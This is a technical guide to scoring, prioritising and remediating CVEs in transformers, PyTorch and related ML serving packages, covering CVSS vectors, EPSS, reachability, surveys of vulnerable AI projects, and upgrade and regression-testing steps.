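OSV has since begun to publish severities, so the first objection has lost much of its force.

Some users add scores themselves. *Get vulnerability score/severity with pip-audit* (matteoannotell, 2023) describes a modified version of pip-audit that looked up each finding in the NVD and added its severity and score to the table. In the sample output, a flaw in the package `py` is High (7.5) and one in `setuptools` is Medium (5.9).

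The pip-audit maintainers did not want to depend on another outside service and said scores would have to come from PyPI or OSV. In the meantime, a team can write a script that reads the CVE numbers from pip-audit's JSON report and looks up each one in OSV. The script should also store who issued each score and which version of the scoring standard they used, since both vary between flaws.

### Calculating a CVSS score

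That standard is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by FIRST, an international association of security teams. According to FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1, the base score describes properties of a flaw that stay the same over time and for all users. Two optional groups of metrics adjust the score, one for changes over time and one for the user's own environment. Databases mostly publish only the base score.

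A vector, a short string of codes, records the choices behind a score. The record for CVE-2026-4372, which the vulnerability database GCVE reproduces, contains a version 3.0 vector with eight codes. Each code stands for one property, and the standard assigns a weight to most of them:

| Code | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AV:L | Attack vector: local | 0.55 |
| AC:L | Attack complexity: low | 0.77 |
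| PR:N | Privileges the attacker needs: none | 0.85 |
| UI:R | Action by another person: required | 0.62 |
| S:U | Scope: the damage stays within the vulnerable component's own permissions | Selects the formula |
| C:H, I:H, A:H | High impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability | 0.56 each |

With the formulas in NVD's *CVSS v3 Equations*, the calculation is:

```
impact         = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³)           = 5.873
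exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62   = 1.835
sum                                                 = 7.708
score          = sum, rounded up to one decimal     = 7.8
```

The record lists the two parts as 5.9 and 1.8, which add up to only 7.7, so anyone checking a score should start from the vector.

Huntr, the platform that took the report, described the flaw as "critical" but gave it a score of 7.8, which is High. NVD has not added its own score. A tool that searches descriptions for "critical" would grade this flaw one level higher than a tool that uses the score.

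### Which vector fits a service that loads models

The attack vector for CVE-2026-4372 is open to dispute. If it were "network", with a weight of 0.85, exploitability would rise to 2.84 and the score to 8.8. If the attack also needed no action by another person, the score would be 9.8, which is rated Critical.

FIRST's guidance on the attack vector for malicious files has been inconsistent. Tripwire's *CVSSv3 Disappointment* compares two FIRST texts, one that classes flaws requiring a user to download malicious content as local and another that classes a malicious PDF as network even if the victim might open it from a USB drive. NVD's analysts have used the local reading. For CVE-2024-45335, an unrelated flaw, they justified "local" by noting where the software parses the file.

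The choice affects which flaws people fix. Flashpoint's *Understanding CVSSv2 and CVSSv3* objects that a typical flaw that lets attackers gain extra permissions on a machine scores 8.4, higher than a flaw that runs code from a malicious document, even though attackers have long favoured such documents. It adds that many organisations make unscheduled fixes only for Critical flaws.

For transformers, "network" is the better description when a model comes from the Hub. The library itself downloads the configuration, and then the attacker's kernel, over the internet. "Local" suits a file that someone has already copied to the server. Whether the attack needs another person's action depends on the service:

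| How the service gets its models | Vector changes | Score for CVE-2026-4372 |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer copies a model to the server and loads it | None | 7.8 |
| An engineer loads a model from the Hub | AV:N | 8.8 |
| Customers with accounts enter a repository name, and the server loads it | AV:N, PR:L, UI:N | 8.8 |
| Anyone can enter a repository name, and the server loads it | AV:N, UI:N | 9.8 |

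In the last two rows the attacker submits the malicious repository, so no employee has to make a mistake. An operator can record this by adding environmental metrics to the vector, which leaves the published score unchanged. For the last row these are `MAV:N/MUI:N`, where M stands for "modified". All four scores are for a server that has the `kernels` package and loads files an attacker may have written, so they don't apply to a server that only loads one trusted model pinned to a commit.

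### Three scores for CVE-2026-5241

The LightGlue flaw, CVE-2026-5241, has three scores from three organisations:

| Issuer | Score | Grade | Attack complexity | Privileges needed | Availability impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat | 7.7 | High | High | Low | None |
| huntr | 8.0 | High | High | None | None |
| NIST | 9.6 | Critical | Low | None | High |

NIST, the US standards institute, runs the NVD. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2026-5241* (2026), a copy of the NVD entry from 4 June, confirms that NIST assigned the 9.6 score and huntr assigned the 8.0. All three issuers agree on the remaining properties, including that the attack works over a network and requires another person to act.

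Most of the gap between huntr's and NIST's scores comes from attack complexity. Changing only that property in huntr's vector raises the score from 8.0 to 9.3, while changing only the availability impact raises it to 8.3. NIST's choices are easier to defend on both points, because the attacker only has to write a suitable `config.json`, and code that runs with the server's permissions can normally shut the service down. Red Hat may have chosen "low" privileges, rather than none, because publishing a repository requires a Hub account.

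huntr also treated two similar flaws differently. CVE-2026-4372 and CVE-2026-5241 both let a configuration file run an attacker's code, but huntr rated the first a local attack of low complexity and the second a network attack of high complexity. The scores, 7.8 and 8.0, are close only because these differences nearly cancel out.

Other sites copy the scores, often without naming the issuer. GitLab gives 8.0 and OSV gives 7.7. Red Hat lists its own 7.7 beside a second 7.7 attributed to cve.org, the CVE Program's website. Both scores come from Red Hat, which added its score to the CVE record, as GCVE's copy of the record shows. TuxCare's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) combines huntr's 8.0 with NIST's vector, which works out to 9.6. Recalculating a score from its vector exposes such mismatches.

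### A PyTorch flaw scored under CVSS 4

GitHub issued the record for CVE-2025-32434, the `torch.load` flaw, and scored it 9.3 under CVSS version 4. NIST scored it 9.8 under version 3.1. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives both scores, and OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives the 9.3. Version 4 replaced the sum of impact and exploitability with a table of scores for groups of similar vectors, so the half-point difference has no meaning in itself.

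Version 4 also describes attacks in more detail. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, it has three levels of user interaction (none, passive and active) and separates the impact on the vulnerable system from the impact on other systems behind it.

GitHub and NIST both assumed that the PyTorch attack needs no action by another person. That assumption fits a server that opens uploaded weights automatically, but not an engineer who downloads a file and loads it. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU109603 Deserialization of Untrusted Data in PyTorch* (2025) lists active user interaction as a requirement and rates the risk High. Adding a user interaction requirement to NIST's CVSS 3.1 vector would lower the score from 9.8 to 8.8.

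NIST made the opposite assumptions about CVE-2026-1839, the `Trainer` flaw. The attacker again supplies a file that a program opens with `torch.load`, but NIST scored this flaw 7.8 because it treated the attack as local and requiring user interaction. The two-point gap comes entirely from those two assumptions, so it is weak evidence that the PyTorch flaw is more dangerous to a particular server.

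A version 4 score can also be high because metrics for threats and the user's environment take their most severe values until someone sets them, according to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023). GitHub's 9.3 is therefore calculated as if attackers already exploit the flaw, whether or not anyone has seen an attack.

### Evidence about exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds three labels to many CVE records. The "exploitation" label is "none", "poc" (a public proof of concept exists) or "active". The "automatable" label indicates whether attackers could run the attack against many targets without manual work. The "technical impact" label is "partial" or "total", depending on how much control of the vulnerable software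 an attacker would gain.

| Flaw | EPSS | Percentile | EPSS date in 2026 | Exploitation | Automatable | Technical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | 0.00479 | 40th | 2 September | None | No | Total |
| CVE-2026-5241 | 0.00597 | 48th | 29 October | Poc | No | Total |
| CVE-2026-1839 | 0.00023 | 7th | 6 June | Poc | No | Total |
| CVE-2025-32434 | 0.0043 | 63rd | 6 June | None | Yes | Total |

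#### EPSS

CVE-2026-4372 has an EPSS score of 0.00479, which is roughly a 1 in 200 chance of exploitation within 30 days. If that rate stayed constant, the chance over a year would be about 6%. The EPSS percentile compares a flaw with others (GitHub, 2024), and about 40% of scored vulnerabilities had a lower estimate than this one.

EPSS estimates the likelihood of exploitation anywhere in the world, so it can't account for one company's server loading any repository a visitor names. EPSS is also trained on detected attacks, and a malicious model file that runs inside a private server may leave little for others to observe. EPSS probably underestimates the likelihood of such attacks, though nobody knows by how much.

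Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a new version of the EPSS model from 15 June 2026. The new version scored 0.633 and the old one 0.514 on the same data, where random guessing scores about 0.025 and perfect ranking scores 1. Empirical Security builds the model and sells services around it, so the measurement is not independent. Critics quoted in daily.dev's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge* argue that EPSS relies on data that arrive too late because attackers now exploit new flaws so quickly.

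The change of EPSS version makes older scores hard to compare with newer ones. In June, a score of 0.0043 put the PyTorch flaw in the 63rd percentile, but in September a slightly higher score of 0.00479 put CVE-2026-4372 only in the 40th. A team that sets an EPSS threshold should review it whenever the scoring model changes.

A flaw without a published CVE record has no EPSS score. CVE-2026-4372 had no score between its fix in March and the publication of its record in May. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security's *Research* reported at least 1,983 CVE numbers that had appeared in public advisories or elsewhere but had no published record yet.

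#### CISA's labels and its list of exploited vulnerabilities

On 26 May, two days after publication, CISA labelled exploitation of CVE-2026-4372 as "none". That label may already have been out of date, because NVD tags huntr's report on the flaw as containing an exploit. Technical impact is "total" for all four flaws, so it does not help rank them.

CISA also keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which lists flaws that attackers have used. A listing is a strong reason to act at once. Because CISA can only list a flaw after someone has noticed and confirmed an attack, a flaw's absence from the catalogue is much weaker evidence that attackers aren't using it.

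#### Statements that a product is not affected

Vendors can publish machine-readable statements, in a format called VEX, about whether a flaw affects their products. Red Hat's statement on CVE-2026-4372 has one product entry, marked "known not affected". The entry is useful to customers who run that product, but an operator can't use it to judge whether a copy of transformers from PyPI is affected.

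A vendor may list one release of a product as affected and another as unaffected. For CVE-2026-5241, Red Hat lists the chatbot images for Ansible Automation Platform 2.5 and 2.7 as affected and the 2.6 image as unaffected. An operator has to match the exact image and build before closing a finding, and check again after adding packages to the image.

### Whether an attacker can reach the vulnerable code

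Vulnerable code is reachable if the deployed service can actually run it. CVE-2026-1839 shows why this matters. Scanners match it by transformers version alone, whichever PyTorch version is installed, but an attack requires all of the following:

1. The environment has a PyTorch version below 2.6.
2. A program uses the `Trainer` class and resumes an interrupted run.
3. An attacker can write or replace the checkpoint it resumes from.

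Printing `torch.__version__` shows whether the first condition is met. This attack fails on 2.6.0 or later, so the other two conditions matter only for older versions. For the second, searching the service's code for `resume_from_checkpoint` is a good start, although another installed package could also call `Trainer`. The third depends on who has write access to the storage. A server that only answers requests normally doesn't meet the second condition, even if it runs an old version of PyTorch.

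Some tools automate part of this work. Socket's *How to Evaluate an SCA with Reachability* distinguishes tools that look for calls to the vulnerable function from less precise ones that check only whether the program loads the module containing it. These lines perform the simpler check for `Trainer`, if they run inside the server's own process:

```
import sys
print("transformers.trainer" in sys.modules)
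```

`True` means the process has loaded the module, though it may never resume a training run. `False` means only that the process has not loaded the module yet.

A tool that looks for calls to a vulnerable function needs the function's name. PyPA's database has a field for this, but someone has to fill it in for each advisory. If the field is empty, the operator has to read the description or the code change that fixed the flaw.

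Reachability analysis could dismiss many findings. OX Security, which sells a reachability tool, cites a 2025 study from KAUST, a Saudi university, that measured a 92.0% false-positive rate in vulnerability scanners across 2,414 open-source repositories. The rate for model servers may be quite different. Reachability analysis can also miss exploitable flaws. In three of the four examples in Konvu's *What Is Reachability Analysis (And Why It Misses Real Vulnerabilities)*, tools marked an exploitable flaw as unreachable. Konvu picked the examples to make its case, so they show that such errors occur but not how often.

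Model frameworks make these errors more likely because data can decide which code runs. A repository's `config.json` can select LightGlue, including the code affected by CVE-2026-5241, even if "LightGlue" appears nowhere in the operator's program. A tool that follows only the calls written in that program could wrongly mark the flaw as unreachable. For flaws in model loading, checking who controls the files is safer than relying on a code search.

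### Grading by score or by context

Grading by score alone is simple. A team chooses one issuer and one version of CVSS, and a script assigns the grades. An auditor can repeat the process without knowing anything about the services, and a manager can't persuade the team to lower a 9.6 to a 4. The rule must name the issuer because issuers can score the same vulnerability differently. CVE-2026-1839 is above a threshold of 7.0 if the team uses NIST's score (7.8), but below it if the team uses huntr's score in the CVE record (6.5) or Red Hat's (6.7).

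The main drawback is the number of flaws to fix. Empirical Security estimates that fixing everything with a score of 7.0 or more would cover over half of all published CVEs, few of which attackers will ever exploit. Scores can also differ greatly from the maintainers' view. Socket reports that CISA gave a score of 9.1 to a flaw in the data-transfer program cURL that cURL's developers considered low in severity.

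Grading by context produces fewer false alarms. In a passage reproduced in *Understanding CVSS v3.1*, FIRST advises users to supplement the base score with an analysis of their environment, including exposure and threats. But lowering a grade requires evidence, which someone who knows the service must take time to gather. If proving that a flaw is unreachable takes two days and upgrading the framework takes an afternoon, upgrading is the better use of time.

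Context can also become a poor reason to downgrade a finding. A vulnerability may be correctly marked "not reachable" and then become reachable six months later, when the team starts loading customers' models on the same server. Nobody receives a warning, because the framework version and the advisory have not changed. Whoever downgrades a finding should therefore record what the downgrade depends on and who will check it again.

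A reasonable compromise is to start from the published score and adjust it only when evidence about the service supports a change.

### A decision procedure

```
1. Does the installed version contain the vulnerable code?
     Shown not to: close the finding as a false match.
     Yes or unknown: continue.
2. Can an attacker's input reach that code in this service?
     Shown not to: grade Low and keep the finding open.
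     Yes or unknown: continue.
3. Take NIST's CVSS 3 vector, or the CVE issuer's if NIST has none.
   Adjust attack vector, privileges and user interaction to the service.
     9.0 or more: Urgent.   7.0 to 8.9: High.   Below 7.0: Medium.
4. Raise the grade to Urgent if CISA lists the flaw as exploited
   or its EPSS exceeds a threshold chosen in advance.
   Never lower a grade because EPSS is low.
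5. Record the date, the evidence and the changes that would
   require a new decision.
```

The team can prefer NIST's scores for convenience, or use another issuer's if it does so consistently. If a flaw has only a CVSS version 4 score, the team can fill in a version 3 vector itself. An organisation can then set a deadline for each grade.

Suppose three services run transformers 4.57.6 and each has one finding to grade. None of the three flaws is on CISA's list or has an EPSS score above the team's threshold.

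| Service | Finding | Code present? | Reachable? | Adjusted score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public demo that loads any Hub repository a visitor names | CVE-2026-4372 | Yes, with `kernels` installed | Yes | 9.8 | Urgent |
| Invoice reader with one trusted model, pinned to a commit | CVE-2026-5241 | Yes | No | Not needed | Low |
| Training server with PyTorch 2.5.1 and shared storage | CVE-2026-1839 | Yes | Unknown | 7.8 | High |

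The demo comes first because a visitor can submit a malicious repository without logging in. This holds even though its finding has a low EPSS and the lower published score of the two flaws that run code from a configuration file. If someone showed that the image lacked `kernels`, the team could grade this finding Low, but CVE-2026-5241 would still affect the demo and need its own grade.

The invoice reader's finding is graded Low, although NIST's score of 9.6 would make it the most urgent of the three if findings were ranked by score alone. The evidence for this grade is the pinned commit identifier, a `config.json` that specifies a different model type, and startup code that loads no other model. The team has to regrade the finding if it removes the pin or lets users choose a model.

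On the training server, engineers resume interrupted runs by hand from a shared folder, and nobody knows who can write to it. Under the grading procedure, "unknown" counts as "yes", so the grade stays at NIST's 7.8. The team can lower it if they check the folder's permissions and find that only trusted staff and jobs can write there. Moving to PyTorch 2.6 or later would remove the condition the attack needs, though the scanner would keep reporting the finding until the server has transformers 5.

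## What surveys of AI repositories have measured

Researchers have found vulnerable software versions in a large share of AI projects. Their rates range from about 1% to over 80%, largely because they counted different things. Most of them read dependency files, but a server may run different versions from those listed.

### Dependency files of 52 language-model projects

Liu and colleagues' survey of 52 open-source language-model projects is the closest to the question. They started with 72 models from an earlier review of research papers, looked for each model's source code on GitHub, and added seven more, including ChatGLM and Qwen, from web searches. If a project had a `requirements.txt` or `setup.py` file listing its required packages, they checked the listed versions against Snyk's vulnerability database.

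| What they counted | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Projects whose dependency file had at least one vulnerable version | 25 of 33 | 75.8% |
| Specifications of transformers that were vulnerable | 18 of 22 | 82% |
| Pins of any package that named a vulnerable version | | 19.8% |
| Ranges of any package that allowed a vulnerable version | | 28.5% |
| Projects that had merged a vulnerability fix | 9 of 52 | 17.3% |

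For someone who hosts models, the transformers row matters most. It covers only 22 projects, so one more or fewer match would change the rate by 4.5 percentage points. It is also out of date. All 22 specifications are older than transformers 5, so each allows some version below 5.3.0. Even if nobody had edited them, all 22 would now match OSV's range for CVE-2026-4372.

The number of projects with a dependency file is uncertain. Liu and colleagues give 30 when they describe their sample and 33 when they report their results, and they don't explain the difference. If 30 is right, the share of affected projects is 83% instead of 75.8%.

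A bigger problem is that a hosted model may not use these files. Liu and colleagues left out models on the Hugging Face Hub because most of them come without source code to analyse. Many operators download a model from the Hub and run it with their own copy of transformers, so they never install the dependencies listed in the `requirements.txt` of the model's GitHub project. The average project in the sample dates from 2021, and an operator can often serve a model of that age on a current framework. The 75.8% measures the risk to people who copy one of these projects and install its dependencies as written.

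Liu and colleagues also did not test whether an attacker could exploit the flaws. In one of their examples, the dependency file for StarCoder, a code-generating model, pinned transformers 4.28.1 and tqdm 4.65.0. They count both pins equally, although transformers loads model files and tqdm draws progress bars. They acknowledge that a project may never call the vulnerable function, and they describe their results as potential exposure.

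To find out who fixes such problems, they searched the projects' histories for words such as "security" and "CVE". They found 914 merged changes, 100 of which fixed a real vulnerability. These fixes came from nine projects, and the most popular projects had the most. In 79 cases the fix was to upgrade a dependency. Half of these upgrades came within 11 days of the fixed version's release, and the slowest took 502 days.

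The 11-day median understates how long maintainers take to upgrade, because it leaves out projects that never upgraded. The count of nine projects may be too low, since a keyword search misses developers who upgrade without mentioning security.

The sample also consists largely of flaws in software that many model servers don't use. TensorFlow, the web framework Django and the server administration tool Ansible account for 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities. One TensorFlow release, 2.1.4, fixed 117 low-severity flaws. The sample's long median delay before disclosure may therefore reflect TensorFlow's history more than that of PyTorch or transformers.

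### Why the rates for pins and ranges are not comparable

Liu and colleagues judged pins and ranges by different standards. They counted a pin as vulnerable if the version it named was vulnerable, but counted a range as vulnerable if it allowed any vulnerable version, even if pip would install a safe one. The higher rate they found for ranges therefore does not support their conclusion that loose requirements increase security risks.

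Mahon, Hou and Yao (2025), in *PyPitfall*, a survey of packages on PyPI, separate these cases. They call the set of versions that a requirement allows S, and the set of vulnerable versions V:

- Exposure is *guaranteed* if S ⊆ V, meaning that every allowed version is vulnerable.
- Exposure is *potential* if S and V overlap but S also contains at least one safe version.

The table applies both approaches to CVE-2026-4372, using OSV's affected range of all versions before 5.3.0. The last column assumes that no other package restricts the version.

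| Requirement | Exposure in PyPitfall's terms | Vulnerable by Liu and colleagues' rule? | Version a new installation would get in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `transformers==4.36.2` | Guaranteed | Yes | 4.36.2 |
| `transformers>=4.44,<5` | Guaranteed | Yes | 4.57.6 |
| `transformers>=4.44` | Potential | Yes | 5.23.0 or later |
| `transformers>=5.3` | None | No | 5.23.0 or later |

Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the third requirement counts against a project as long as the requirement's lower bound stays at 4.44, even if Hugging Face releases fixed versions.

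Across PyPI, the measured exposure rate depends heavily on whether potential exposure counts. Mahon and colleagues worked out the dependencies of the latest versions of 378,573 packages. They found guaranteed exposure in 4,655 packages (1.2%) and potential exposure in another 141,044 (37%), about thirty times as many. Nobody seems to have recalculated Liu and colleagues' rates with this distinction, but a gap that large could easily reverse the ranking of pinned versions and version ranges.

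Potential exposure can still become actual exposure on an old server. If an environment already has transformers 4.44.0, running `pip install "transformers>=4.44"` keeps that version because it meets the requirement. pip upgrades it only if someone requests an upgrade or another requirement needs a newer version.

PyPitfall's totals are rough. Mahon and colleagues checked only 67 CVEs, which they found by searching vulnerability databases for "Python library", so they missed many known flaws. They also could not work out the dependencies of 38.6% of the packages they tried. Some of these packages needed a newer version of Python than the researchers' machines had, and one depended on itself through a chain of 75 steps.

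The number of potential exposures could also be too high, because the researchers' program checked each requirement separately, and another package in the same dependency tree may rule out the vulnerable versions. One package, urllib3, which handles web requests, accounts for 71% of the packages with potential exposure. The survey also counts an abandoned package the same as a popular one, so 1.2% is not an estimate for software in use.

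### Applications on Hugging Face Spaces

Hugging Face Spaces are closer to hosted models than GitHub projects are, because Hugging Face runs them. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) studied 3,859 applications on Hugging Face as they stood on 18 July 2025. They read each application's `requirements.txt`, traced all direct and indirect dependencies of the listed packages, and checked the versions against several vulnerability databases, including OSV.

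One survey of AI repositories found that 49% of the applications had at least one vulnerable dependency. For about 70% of those applications, a fixed version of at least one vulnerable dependency existed, so the owners of roughly 1,300 applications could have removed some vulnerabilities by upgrading. A few applications had more than 35 vulnerable dependencies.

The 49% isn't directly comparable with Liu and colleagues' 75.8% because the denominators differ. Ma and colleagues divided by all the applications they collected, whereas Liu and colleagues left out projects without a dependency file. Dividing Liu and colleagues' 25 affected projects by all 52 gives 48%.

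Dependency chains were most often seven levels long (46.61% of chains), and the longest had 15 levels. Someone who reads only the top level can therefore miss most of what an application installs. PyPitfall similarly found guaranteed exposures an average of 4.1 levels down, while the average package's dependencies went only 2.3 levels deep.

These results still come from requirements files, which do not list everything a Space installs. Ma and colleagues also do not explain which version they assumed when a line gave only a package name or a version range. Most of the sample's 36 categories have about 130 applications each, so the sample does not reflect how common each category is on the platform.

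The image library pillow had the most critical vulnerabilities, with 36, followed by langchain, which connects language models to other tools, with 24, and the machine-learning framework PaddlePaddle, with 20. All three had more than transformers or PyTorch, so an operator who upgrades only those two could leave many serious vulnerabilities in place.

*Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger survey, covering 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, with data from September 2024 to December 2025. It reports that 139,475 applications, or 14%, run outdated development kits, such as old versions of Gradio, with known flaws that let an attacker run code. This rate is lower than Ma and colleagues' 49% at least partly because the survey covers fewer packages and only one serious type of flaw. Duplicated applications may have raised the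 rate. The survey is good evidence that old versions stay in use on hosting platforms, but it does not give a rate for transformers or PyTorch.

### Versions chosen by language models

Developers often ask language models to write code and list its dependencies. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, tested how safe the library versions chosen by the models are. They gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow. The models had to write a version number beside each import in one test and a `requirements.txt` in the other. A task counted as vulnerable if the answer included at least one library version with a known CVE.

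| Result, from the lowest model to the highest | Version beside each import | Requirements file |
|---|---|---|
| Library mentions with a version | 26.8–95.2% | 6.5–59.2% |
| Tasks with a vulnerable version | 36.7–55.7% | 21.8–44.3% |

The models tended to choose the same outdated versions. When they gave a version for requests, a package for fetching web pages, it was 2.31.0 in 75% of cases. The versions they chose were typically released 9 to 31 months before their training data ended. Between 72% and 91% of the CVEs were already public by that cutoff, so the models could in principle have avoided them.

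The rates do not apply to Python code in general, because Wang and colleagues used only libraries with at least one recorded CVE. They also filled in missing versions with the newest release as of February 2026, which could be vulnerable too. In the requirements-file test, GPT-5.4 gave a version for only about 176 of its 2,728 library mentions, yet the researchers list 427 vulnerable versions for it. At least 251 of those must have been newest releases that the researchers filled in. The second column is therefore a poor measure of the models' own choices when they rarely give versions.

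The first column is better evidence of what models specify, but many of the answers would never be deployed because their packages do not install. Depending on the model, only 7.6% to 26.3% of tasks had a vulnerable version and passed the researchers' installation and compatibility checks.

Prompting the models to avoid versions with known CVEs made little difference. Giving them a suitable version for each library worked much better, reducing the share of vulnerable tasks to between 10.9% and 27.6%. For 95% of the vulnerable versions, no release with the same major version number was free of CVEs, so a small upgrade would not have cleared them all. No transformers 4 release is free of CVEs either. The ten models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer models may choose better versions.

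In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested coding agents, which install packages themselves. The agents installed a vulnerable pinned version in all 270 test runs, although one model often pointed out the flaw afterwards.

### Flaws that spread with model files

A model can also inherit a flaw from another model's files. Such flaws have little to do with framework versions, but the term "vulnerable models" in surveys may refer to either kind. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines 16,977 models on the Hub that the security company Protect AI had flagged for problems such as weights files that could run code when loaded and backdoors hidden in a model's structure.

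The researchers found that 3,757 of the flagged models (22%) had been reused in at least one GitHub project, and that 1,239 Spaces referred to a flagged model. A flag does not prove that someone planted an attack. For example, the flagged models include YOLO11, an object-detection model, in the repository of its own developer, Ultralytics.

Flaws can also spread through fine-tuning, in which someone trains an existing model further and often publishes the result as a new one. Nguyen and colleagues found 419 models fine-tuned from 136 of the flagged ones, and 43 of the 419 were flagged too. Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent model, only 57 had a flagged parent, so inheritance from a parent explains few of the known cases.

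The true number could be higher because scanners have not examined every model. One flagged model, a text classifier called `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, has 24 fine-tuned descendants. Only four had moved to the safer safetensors format, and most of the 24 had never been scanned.

Fine-tuning does not pass on a framework version in this way, because whoever hosts the new model chooses the version it runs on. To find malicious weights, a host has to check every model's files, even if all its models share one image.

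### Scans of running services

Two surveys covered services running on the public internet. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reports 320,102 services across 15 frameworks for deploying language models and focuses on insecure settings and missing access controls.

*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) reports that 28,870 of 63,243 reachable services (45.6%) ran a version with at least one serious known vulnerability. The reachable services were among 353,211 that the researchers found with FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices and services.

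Three programs account for 91.6% of the vulnerable services: Ollama, which runs language models; Open WebUI, which provides a chat page; and Dify, which is used to build AI applications. Only about 2,400 vulnerable services run other software. The sample also consists of services that strangers can find, so it may not represent models that companies keep behind a login.

No published scan seems to have measured which versions of transformers or PyTorch are running on live services. This is hard to measure from outside because a model server does not normally report which libraries it has loaded. A search engine can identify a program like Ollama from its responses, but two services with identical web pages can run different versions of transformers. Hosting companies could measure this more easily. Hugging Face could read the installed versions from the Spaces it builds, and AWS could count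 how many endpoints still use each of its prebuilt images.

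## Removing the vulnerable version, and what to do when the fix will not install

A fix can spread slowly. By Pluto Security's count, weekly downloads of fixed transformers versions overtook those of versions vulnerable to CVE-2026-4372 on 5 April 2026, 32 days after the fix came out. In late May, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. Some operators had not heard of the flaw, and others were running models that fail on any fixed version.

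The repair is routine for most models. The operator chooses a target version, resolves the environment's dependencies, rebuilds the image, tests every model on it, releases it in stages and scans what is running.

### Choosing the target version

The lowest usable version is the highest of the fixed versions for the findings the operator wants to clear. For a server on transformers 4.57.6, it rises with each flaw added:

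| Flaws to clear | Lowest transformers version |
|---|---|
| CVE-2026-1839 | 5.0.0 |
| The above and CVE-2026-4372 | 5.3.0 |
| The above and CVE-2026-5241 | 5.5.0 |
| The above and CVE-2026-80047 | 5.17.0 |

The lowest version with the fix brings the fewest changes, but it soon becomes outdated. With version 5, Hugging Face moved from a minor release every five weeks to one every week, according to the release notes that NewReleases reproduces. Testing takes about the same effort for any version, so it makes sense to try a recent release first and move back towards the minimum if a model fails.

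The serving framework also has to allow the target version of transformers. vLLM 0.21.0 excludes 5.3.0 and 5.5.0, so an operator who copies either from the table will get a dependency conflict. A version that vLLM allows may still be newer than the one its developers worked with. The notes for vLLM 0.27.0 list transformers 5.14.1, which is too old to fix CVE-2026-80047. Transformers 5.17.0 may work with vLLM 0.27.0, but the operator has to test the combination.

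### Resolving the environment and rebuilding the image

Upgrading transformers can require new versions of other packages, so the whole environment needs a new resolution. One tool for this is pip-compile, which reads a short list of direct dependencies and writes a requirements file with an exact pin for every package. Suppose the list, `requirements.in`, contains `vllm` and `transformers>=5.17.0`:

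```
pip-compile --upgrade-package transformers requirements.in
pip-audit --no-deps -r requirements.txt
```

The first command keeps the existing pins that are compatible with the new transformers version. The second checks the result for known vulnerabilities before anyone builds an image.

Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, explains why vLLM's developers pin transitive packages as well. The same test would pass on a Monday and crash on a Wednesday, although no related code had changed, because the build had picked up a new release of FlashInfer, a library of graphics-card routines, without anyone noticing. Transformers and its dependencies caused similar failures. Such failures stopped being a regular problem once the developers pinned everything and ran the full test suite each time they updated the pins.

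Upgrading vLLM usually changes PyTorch too. Version 0.20.0 moved to PyTorch 2.11, and version 0.27.0 moved to 2.13. This clears vulnerability findings for the old PyTorch version, but if the model's output changes after the upgrade, it is harder to tell which package caused it. Upgrading PyTorch and transformers in separate steps avoids this problem, if the version limits allow it.

The next step is to build the shared image once, without cached layers, and use it for both tests and production. vLLM's test and release images, for example, differ only in the top layer. The new image should get a new name, because overwriting the old one makes it hard to tell which servers are running the new one.

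### Testing each model

An operator needs results from the old image to compare with, so the tests begin before the upgrade. For each model, the operator saves a few hundred typical inputs, the resulting tokens and outputs, and measurements of speed and memory. This script then checks a language model on the new image:

```
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

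saved = torch.load("baseline.pt", weights_only=True)

tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("/model")
assert [tok(t)["input_ids"] for t in saved["texts"]] == saved["ids"]

model, info = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "/model", dtype=torch.bfloat16, output_loading_info=True)
assert not info["missing_keys"] and not info["mismatched_keys"]

with torch.no_grad():
    for ids, old in zip(saved["ids"], saved["logits"]):
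        new = model(torch.tensor([ids])).logits[0]
        print((new.float() - old.float()).abs().max().item())
```

#### Loading

A model can load without an error and still be broken. If a weight has no stored value, transformers sets it randomly, and the model produces nonsense. The script therefore stops if any weights are missing or have the wrong shape. The test should use the same `trust_remote_code` setting as production, or it may run different code.

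A version mismatch can cause an error that looks like a faulty installation. LMMs Engine, a training program, checks the transformers version when it starts and leaves out models that don't support that version. According to LMMs Engine, users then see a "module not found" error.

#### Tokenizer output

The token numbers must match exactly, because even one changed token can alter an answer. Version 5 makes changes likely because Hugging Face merged its "fast" and "slow" tokenizers into one family. According to vLLM's tracker of version 5 problems, XVERSE-7B-Chat fails on version 5 because of conflicting settings for the space before a text's first word. The test texts should include leading spaces, accents, emoji, program code and complete conversations in the model's chat format.

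Models that accept images need a similar check on the image processor's output. Version 5 keeps only the fast variant of each processor, and its results may differ slightly from those of the slow variant.

#### Numerical comparison

The script's last lines compare logits, the scores a language model gives each possible next token. These rarely match exactly, because adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. To find an acceptable difference, the operator can run the old image on two machines and measure how much its results vary. A difference many times larger than that needs an explanation.

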